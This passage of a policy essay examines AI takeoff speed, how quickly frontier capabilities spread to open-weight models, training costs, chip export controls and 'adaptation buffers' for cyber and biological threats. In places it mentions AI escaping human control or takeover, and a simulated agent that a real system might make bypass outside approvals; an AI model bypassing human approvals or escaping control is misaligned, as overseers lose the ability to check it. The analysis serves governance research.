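Both authors still defend the framework, but Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that it applies unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", and doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. Much of the dispute with people like Christiano is therefore about how likely an intelligence explosion is, and how much would change outside the laboratory if one happened.

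Critics have attacked other parts of the view. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and that companies could pay people to record any task AI can't yet do and then train on the recordings. This leaves out speed, which matters for governance even if AI eventually does all human work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a tool, but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

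Ordinary institutions might slow down even a superintelligence. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, a superintelligent agent made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. When some steps required slow outside approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast. The simulated agent could not bypass the approvals, but a real one might.

### Short timelines with slow transformation

People can agree that AGI is coming soon and still recommend opposite policies. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. Cotra thinks the real divide is over how fast that transformation will be.

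Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the previous, human-only pace, would those fields then make each calendar year?

- On the classic fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely changes. It then produces technology that would have taken people centuries, within months or even days.
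- On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI has to automate physical work such as making chips before the feedback becomes strong. People would see more change beforehand, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years.
- Most sceptics, Cotra suspects, expect research to go modestly faster, or AI merely to keep progress from slowing down.

The value of slowing down depends on how much AI will speed up research. An extra year to adapt would be very valuable if AI were about to compress a century of technological progress into a year or two, but less valuable if research were going to speed up by a tenth, because there would be much less to adapt to.

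Cotra's account explains why Narayanan can remain calm despite so much progress in AI, but the claim about what sceptics believe is an impression, not a survey result. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines often mean a milder version of AGI, so some of the apparent gap between AGI and transformation again comes from definitions. People who agreed on the speed of transformation could still disagree about whether AI would remain under control.

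### When a lead becomes decisive

The speed of transformation also affects how much a small lead matters. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If AI speeds up weapons technology so that each year brings a year and a half of progress at the old pace, the lead amounts to nine months of old-pace progress. If each year brings 200 years of progress, the lead amounts to a century, and the leader could probably impose its will on everyone else.

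Software leads can grow in a similar way, but they widen by themselves only if progress accelerates. Suppose that in the feedback model r is 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the rival starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's. Six months later it is about three times as efficient, and after another six months about 12 times. With r at 0.8, the ratio would slowly shrink.

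Even a widening lead may not be decisive. A rival could steal the leader's model, or attack its data centres before the leader had used its better software to develop weapons. A developer also may not know how far ahead it is. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that some research is secret and that new algorithms can reduce the need for computing power. The essay concludes that this uncertainty makes pursuing global dominance risky and favours cooperation.

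### One project or several

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI efforts into one project. The strongest reason is that a merger would end the race between American companies. A company that finds a fault in its model may hesitate to stop for a month if a competitor would overtake it. This matters more in a fast takeoff, when a company that stopped for a month might never catch up. But a merger wouldn't remove foreign competitors. China might see a national project as a bid for a decisive advantage and speed up in response.

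A single project could be more or less secure than several companies. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their most advanced model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project would be safer if its own chance was below 27%. It could put all its guards and security engineers in one place and might get more help from the intelligence services. But it would also be a more attractive target, and one successful theft could expose all the country's best methods.

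The danger of concentrated power counts against a single project. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warns that even under the present arrangement, one to three companies could take over all the jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret, and could eventually command armies of robots. Having several projects therefore doesn't guarantee that power is widely shared, but it does let staff who object to what one company is doing leave for another, and it lets outsiders compare rival companies' AIs. A single project would remove both checks.

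A fast takeoff makes this choice harder, because it strengthens the case for ending the race but makes the winner more powerful. If one project's lead grew quickly enough, three projects might in effect become one, controlled by whoever was ahead. A government that expected this might prefer to choose who is in control, with courts and legislators involved. A merger would be less useful in a slow takeoff, because a company that paused for a month could catch up and regulators would have time to deal with reckless competitors.

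It would be easier to merge several projects later than to break up one that had gained a decisive lead. That favours keeping several for now, while companies adopt common security standards and agree on when they would all slow down. But if a merger took a year to arrange and the takeoff lasted a year, a government that waited for the first warning sign would finish the merger too late.

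## What it takes to build, copy or run a powerful system

A government that pauses or merges its own AI companies controls only the systems that nobody else can build or obtain. Whether anyone else can depends on the access threshold, which covers several barriers, though people often speak of it as one. Training a powerful system from scratch is much harder than obtaining one that already exists, and running it at useful scale is a separate problem. A criminal group that could never train a leading model may be able to download one overnight and afford to run ten copies of it, but not a million.

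### Who can do what in late 2026

Only a few companies can train a model at the frontier. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and Google's latest was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Several companies can train models that are some months behind, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Amazon in the United States. Part of the difference is due to chips, though a company also needs engineers who know how to use them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

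Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 24 times as much computation as training GPT-4, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (early 2026) took about a quarter as much. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and the price of computation has halved every two years, Grok 4 cost about $1 billion and Kimi K2.5 about $10 million. These very rough figures cover only the training runs, not salaries or failed experiments. The largest runs of late 2026 probably cost more.

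Some dangerous models could take far less computation to train than general-purpose ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) mention in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that similar specialised tools could help someone develop biological weapons. A threshold based on the computation used to train general-purpose models would miss such tools.

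There are three main ways to obtain a system without training it from scratch:

- **Downloading it.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. This can't be undone, because copies remain on private computers even if the developer changes its mind.
- **Stealing it.** Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states and major terrorist groups might try. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic that Christiano described suggest that some less capable groups might succeed too.
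- **Imitating it.** In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers suspect that Z.ai made its model GLM-5.2 partly in this way, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had come out only about eight weeks earlier.

A developer can also improve a model it already has. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training (noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Both models have published weights, so another group with enough skill could try the same thing without paying for the initial training.

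The hardware needed to run a powerful system depends on what someone wants to do with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs 320 gigabytes of memory. That is about ten times what a top gaming card has, but it fits on one large server, which people can rent. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A government that wanted to run millions of AI researchers would need a large share of the world's chips.

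### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, and that the computation needed to recognise images to a fixed standard halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Over two years, cheaper chips cut the cost by a factor of 2 and better algorithms by a factor of about 6.3, so together they cut it by a factor of nearly 13, which means the cost halves every six and a half months.

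If the cost keeps halving at a steady rate, then after time t it is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the cost today and h is the halving time. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion now and an actor has $10 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 halvings. If it halves every eight months, the actor has to wait about four and a half years, and if it halves every four months, about two and a quarter.

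Measured rates mostly fall between those two. The cost of training one image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months. For language models, Tadepalli's figure is that the computation needed falls 2.5-fold a year, which means it halves every nine months. Once cheaper chips are included, the cost halves about every six and a half months.

Comparing individual models can suggest a much faster fall. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, with an estimated 86th or so of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed would halve about once a month.

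| Halving time | Source of the rate | Wait until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Illustration | 4.4 years |
| 6.5 months | Long-run trends in chips and algorithms | 3.6 years |
| 4 months | Illustration | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | Grok 4 compared with Kimi K2.5 | 7 months |

The monthly rate is a poor guide to technical progress. Grok 4 seems to have used a lot of computation for the score it reached, though Epoch AI marks its estimate for the model as speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth of the computation, though that estimate is speculative too. Most of the 86-fold difference therefore probably reflects differences between companies rather than seven months of progress.

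But the reason a capability has become cheap doesn't matter to an actor with $10 million. A follower may pay much less than the formula predicts if it can learn from published methods, start from published weights or train on a leader's outputs. The long-run rate is a better guide to how soon someone could build a system independently, and most followers will have the capability before then.

### Old capabilities spread while the leaders move on

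Cheaper training helps followers and leaders at the same time. Pilz and colleagues express this as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into a model's performance, p. Chips improve f_h and algorithms improve f_a. There are two consequences. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, which they call the access effect, and a fixed amount of money buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

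In one thought experiment, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large developer has a more capable model. DeepSeek's models show the performance effect, in which the same amount of computation produces a better model, on a small scale. Its December 2025 model used almost the same computation as its May 2025 model but scored about four points higher on Epoch AI's index.

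The leaders may pull further ahead than this simple model implies, because they have been increasing their budgets much faster than anyone else. They also hire many of the best researchers and keep their discoveries secret. The lead shrinks if a capability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more spending now improves them very little and followers can catch up. The model also leaves out downloading and theft, which let actors use systems they didn't train.

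The gap between an actor's system and the best one matters if the actor has to beat a rival. Otherwise, the system's absolute capability matters. In financial trading, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, so a follower gains little from reaching last year's level. The same may be true of two opposing armies. But a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough. If last year's best model was good enough, the leaders' progress since then doesn't make the terrorist's copy any less useful.

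The gap can still matter in that case because it gives defenders time. Someone with the better model might find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them, though Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for an agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. The main thing to measure in a race between countries is therefore the size of the lead, while for misuse it is the date when a dangerous level of capability becomes widely available.

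### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the gap between a leading model and a follower count the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index and includes only models that the public can use. Epoch AI has made similar comparisons for open-weight models and, separately, for Chinese models.

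Other studies have looked at particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines tests of hacking ability. So does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which includes simulated attacks on whole networks. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, uses METR's data on task length in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

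| What was compared | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| General ability since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
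| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open-weight models | 8 to 10 months |

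The followers do worse on tests with private questions, probably because developers can, deliberately or not, train their models on material that resembles a public test. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. Even so, the best open-weight models have become commercially useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

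A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. The four-month lag reported by Epoch AI corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag measures how recently the leader was at the follower's level, so the follower could need much longer to reach the leader's present level if the leader has just made a big jump. Conversely, a small percentage gap can hide a lag of months, because a few points near the top of a test can take that long to gain. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that only 2.7% separated the best American and Chinese models.

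These figures probably understate the gap to the most advanced systems in existence. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and outsiders can measure the gap only from the date a company reveals a result.

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so its newer figure is an improvement for the followers. But Epoch AI's general figure rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The company doubted its own forecast, which rested on a single benchmark, and on that day Raschka found a gap of three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind at its release a month earlier, and the lag had grown by a day every day since because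 no newer open-weight model had replaced it.

Claude Mythos Preview provides the best test so far of how quickly a dangerous skill spreads. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access because it could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. AISI warned in the summer that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by September. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers independently found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on six versions of Firefox. A skill that one company had held back thus became available to anyone within five months, although Barry's results suggest that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview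 at hacking overall.

### Whether heavy use of computing raises the threshold again

Newer models often do better when given more computation for a problem. If the dangerous uses of AI need enormous amounts of computation, someone who has downloaded a model might still be unable to do much harm.

A single attack costs too little to stop many people. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 for each version. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack against a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek's model didn't. On easier tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

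The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack could take more attempts and money. Even a hundred runs at $46 each would cost only $4,600. Cost alone would keep out a well-funded criminal group only if a task needed thousands of times as much computation.

Large-scale use, by contrast, takes a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's whole fleet of chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. A university with a stolen copy of the model could do only a tiny fraction of that work. If China obtained the model and had about 10% of the world's computing power to America's 72%, it could run about a seventh as many copies as America, unless it rented chips abroad. The need for computing power therefore does more to protect a leading country's advantage in research than to prevent one person from misusing a model. Even that protection weakens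 as chips accumulate, and the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

### Years or months

Some people expect dangerous systems to stay with a handful of actors for years. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data it would need for a competitive frontier model. Others expect such systems to spread within months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that developers will openly release highly capable models unless governments intervene more than they do now.

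People who expect powerful AI to stay with a few actors and people who expect it to spread may be talking about different systems. Two or three companies can keep the most advanced systems to themselves for years, even if each new capability becomes public six months later. Someone who fears that one country will gain a decisive advantage has reason to watch the leaders, while someone who fears an engineered pandemic has reason to watch what anyone can download. But the two sides would still disagree about a system that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. The first thinks that building or running it will take far more computing power than most actors have, and the second thinks that somebody will soon publish it or a close imitation.

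The record since 2024 favours the second side, because open-weight models have repeatedly matched the leaders' earlier scores within a few months. However, that record depends on a few developers, who could stop publishing their weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI lists its 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has also withheld the weights of some of its stronger models, while Amazon has moved towards publishing its weights. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing, most actors would have to steal a system, imitate one or train their own, and the time they need to catch up could grow from months to years.

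One piece of evidence that would help decide the question is whether the next dangerous ability that a company holds back appears in an open-weight model within six months, as the one in Mythos Preview did. Private tests would be the best way to check, because they are harder to prepare for.

Another is how much training the ability needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that other countries could detect and disrupt a huge training run fairly easily, but might get no warning if someone needed only a little post-training on an existing model. GLM-5.3 is some evidence that post-training can add a lot of hacking ability, though Z.ai is a skilled company and hasn't shown that a small group could do the same. Testers could find out by giving teams with small budgets a published model in a secure setting and measuring how far they got. If the teams kept failing at biological tasks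 while the leading developers' models succeeded, the lawyer who expects a few giant data centres to remain the bottleneck would have a good case as far as biological dangers are concerned. If a university laboratory succeeded in a few weeks, the biologist would be right to assume that others could too.

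## Restricting access or preparing for wide access

If dangerous AI continues to need a few giant data centres, as the lawyer in the earlier example believes, governments can control it through a handful of developers and their chip suppliers. If the biologist is right and ordinary hardware will soon be enough, the same controls only postpone wide access. They may still be worthwhile if someone uses the delay to build defences.

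In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Frontier targets are the most advanced systems at any given time, which only a few developers can afford to build. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, and the number of people who can afford it grows over time.

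Toner compares the second case to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that controlling them still took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

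### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips depend on frontier AI staying expensive to develop. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. They can therefore work against a rival state even if some chips are smuggled in. For example, if Chinese companies would buy a million advanced chips without the controls, and smugglers bring in 100,000, the controls have cut the supply by 90%. A terrorist group that needs eight chips could still get them.

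Since 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced chips to China, though its policy on granting them has changed. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case.

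Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China had been limiting imports too, to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those chips would be enough for a cluster of the size Toner describes.

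Lee and Thompson set out both sides of the dispute over selling advanced chips to China. Opponents compare the chips to enriched uranium and say that whatever a Chinese company buys is effectively available to the Chinese army. They also doubt that China can make its own, because it has spent more than $200 billion trying since 2014. Ben Buchanan, a former AI official in the Biden administration, argues that no Chinese company has ever trained a model on Chinese chips, but this is too strong, since Huawei has trained some of its models on its own chips. Supporters of sales care most about whose technology the world adopts. They say that if America stops selling, Chinese companies will work harder on a replacement and may come to dominate the market, as they did with solar panels.

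The case for selling assumes that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. The stock in Hong Kong is evidence against that, since Beijing was holding back chips that Washington was willing to license and Chinese companies wanted. The case against selling is about frontier targets and has little to do with whether criminals can download older models. It is strongest for people who expect a small lead in AI to become decisive.

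The newest American rule concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that chips may reach China through these countries, though it exempts many American buyers.

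"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing speed. An H200 chip has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. A frontier training run needs far more than that, but the threshold is almost a hundred times the number of chips in the single server that can run GLM-5.3. The rule could limit how many AI researchers a Chinese company can run on rented chips, but it won't affect somebody running one copy of a model.

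Restrictions on chips are difficult to enforce. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025, after inspections suggested that Megaspeed didn't want anyone to look at some of the boxes. Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps locate chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

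Senators from both parties were dissatisfied. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked why the government allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

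### Security, staged release and open weights

Developers can also restrict access to the models themselves, but this works only until somebody else makes or publishes an equivalent.

Securing model weights is most useful to a country that wants to keep a lead. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, other states will probably steal the leading American models, and with them much of the American advantage, unless the government helps with security or requires it. Good security keeps a dangerous ability from criminals only until a similar model is free to download. The ideal level of security also depends on the strategy. For deterrence by sabotage, developers must keep terrorists out but leave rival governments able to see and disrupt the developers' progress.

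In a staged release, a company gives a new model to selected users before everyone else. Anthropic's cautious release of Claude Mythos Preview gained at most about five months before GLM-5.3 had a similar skill. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and cut off customers. Those protections disappear once people can run a capable model on their own hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that nobody can then detect work on chemical or biological weapons, enforce the model's safeguards or check what it is for.

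Limits on open weights would close the easiest route to a powerful model. The best argument for them is that publishing a model can't be undone, while a company that waits six months can still publish. But a government's limits bind only the developers it can reach. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave attackers with the models they would probably choose anyway. Some researchers hope to train models that nobody can adapt for dangerous tasks even with access to the weights, which would remove much of the conflict over open weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists this as an open question.

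The United States recently loosened its export policy on AI model weights. A November rule removed an export classification that the Biden administration had created for certain weights in January 2025 and that the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce.

China may be moving toward restricting access. On 16 October it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of some advanced AI chip designs.

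For other listed technologies, companies would need permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. So it wouldn't end the publication of Chinese models, but it might let Beijing block the release of a particularly capable one. If Beijing often did so, limits on open weights elsewhere would become much more useful.

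### Adaptation buffers

Toner agrees that terrorists could use advanced AI for catastrophic attacks, but thinks trying to keep it from them indefinitely would fail and damage freedom. She proposes making better use of the "adaptation buffer", the period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities more clearly. Trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons improve these forecasts. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its models were close to having this ability.

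The value of restricting access depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it. Suppose a leading model gains a dangerous ability in January and a free model has it in July. If the defence takes four months to put in place, it will be ready in time and further restriction adds little. If it takes ten months, four months of extra delay or earlier warning could prevent a disaster. If it takes ten years, preventing harm depends almost entirely on restriction, and a delay of a few months hardly helps.

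Some of the preparations don't involve AI. To protect computer systems, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building each new ability into defensive software before attackers have it, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For pandemics, the suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

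Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread by helping people avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, which aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes one such technology, AI that learns what normal activity looks like and responds to suspicious activity, such as a fraudulent payment or a malicious DNA design.

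Toner admits that the approach could fail. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, perhaps during an economic or geopolitical crisis. A new technique might also make models that have already spread much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 was a step in that direction.

The case for adaptation doesn't apply to AI that escapes human control. People have often adapted to new weapons, but never to machines more capable than themselves. In Toner's experience, many people who call for nonproliferation are at least as worried about an AI takeover as about terrorists, and when pressed, they say they want only a delay of a year or two. Their views are much closer to Toner's than they appear in the public debate.

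### Why cyberattacks favour quick defence

A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, so a developer can offer it to millions of users the day it is ready. The main difficulty for defenders is getting every user to install the fix, because an attacker needs only one who hasn't.

In October 2026, PHP's maintainers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. An estimated 70% of websites use this programming language, and security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes came out on 21 October, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

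By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That is encouraging, though five days is short and the defenders were lucky that friendly researchers reported the flaws. A news site can also restrict access for a few days much more easily than a power station can shut down.

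Defenders have done less well against attacks that exploit ordinary carelessness. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attackers' methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

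So the defences already existed, but many organisations hadn't adopted them. Tighter restrictions now would do little to stop these attacks, because nobody can recall the open models, and buyers of resold access have already got past one company's controls. Toner's proposal to help ordinary organisations improve their security fits the problem better. But organisations that have neglected basic precautions for years may not use five more months well, so governments may have to require or pay for the improvements.

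### Why biological weapons are harder

Defending against a new pathogen is much slower than fixing a software flaw, because a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics before it protects anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives a more general reason for pessimism about defensive acceleration. If powerful AI spreads widely, terrorists will eventually have it. Some of them, such as suicide attackers, don't fear retaliation, so defenders can't deter them and have to block their attacks. The defences would have to work against every weapon capable of mass destruction, and keep working as the weapons improved. MIRI's authors don't expect this, because they think some weapons, particularly biological ones, will be much easier to use than to stop.

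But a defence against a pandemic can succeed without protecting everyone. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each person would normally infect three others. If clean air in buildings cuts transmission by 40% and masks cut what remains by another 40%, the number falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.08, and the outbreak still grows slowly. A third measure that cuts transmission by a further 20% lowers it to 0.86, and the outbreak dies out, although none of the three measures would be enough alone. If each person would normally infect ten others, the same three measures would leave the number at 2.9.

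Whether defence can work depends on how dangerous a pathogen AI could help someone make, and on how many defensive measures are in place beforehand. Fitting air filters in most buildings would take years. Free models are only months behind the leading ones, so MIRI's pessimism seems justified for the near future, even if defence could eventually work.

Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials and equipment as well as advice. Screening DNA orders also restricts access, but at a physical bottleneck, so it could work even after the AI has spread. MIRI researchers think that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some of the risk at little cost, and that strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies would make defensive acceleration more viable. They add that these controls would probably need much more government involvement than the light regulation that supporters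 of defensive acceleration have in mind.

A government could reasonably treat cyberattacks and biological weapons differently. For cyberattacks, it could accept that models will spread and use short delays to release fixes. For biological weapons, it could try to keep the most capable models private for longer while it puts screening and other defences in place.

### Concentrated power and weaker defenders

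The main objection to restricting access is that it leaves a few companies or governments with abilities nobody else has. It may also weaken defenders. For example, a hospital that can't use the best model to look for flaws in its own systems might be attacked by a hostile state that has stolen a copy.

Defenders can use a model even if its weights are private. The PHP researchers did their audits with models from OpenAI and Google, neither of which publishes the weights of its best systems. This works when anyone can pay to use the model. If only selected customers can use it, somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and may well overlook the volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies rely on.

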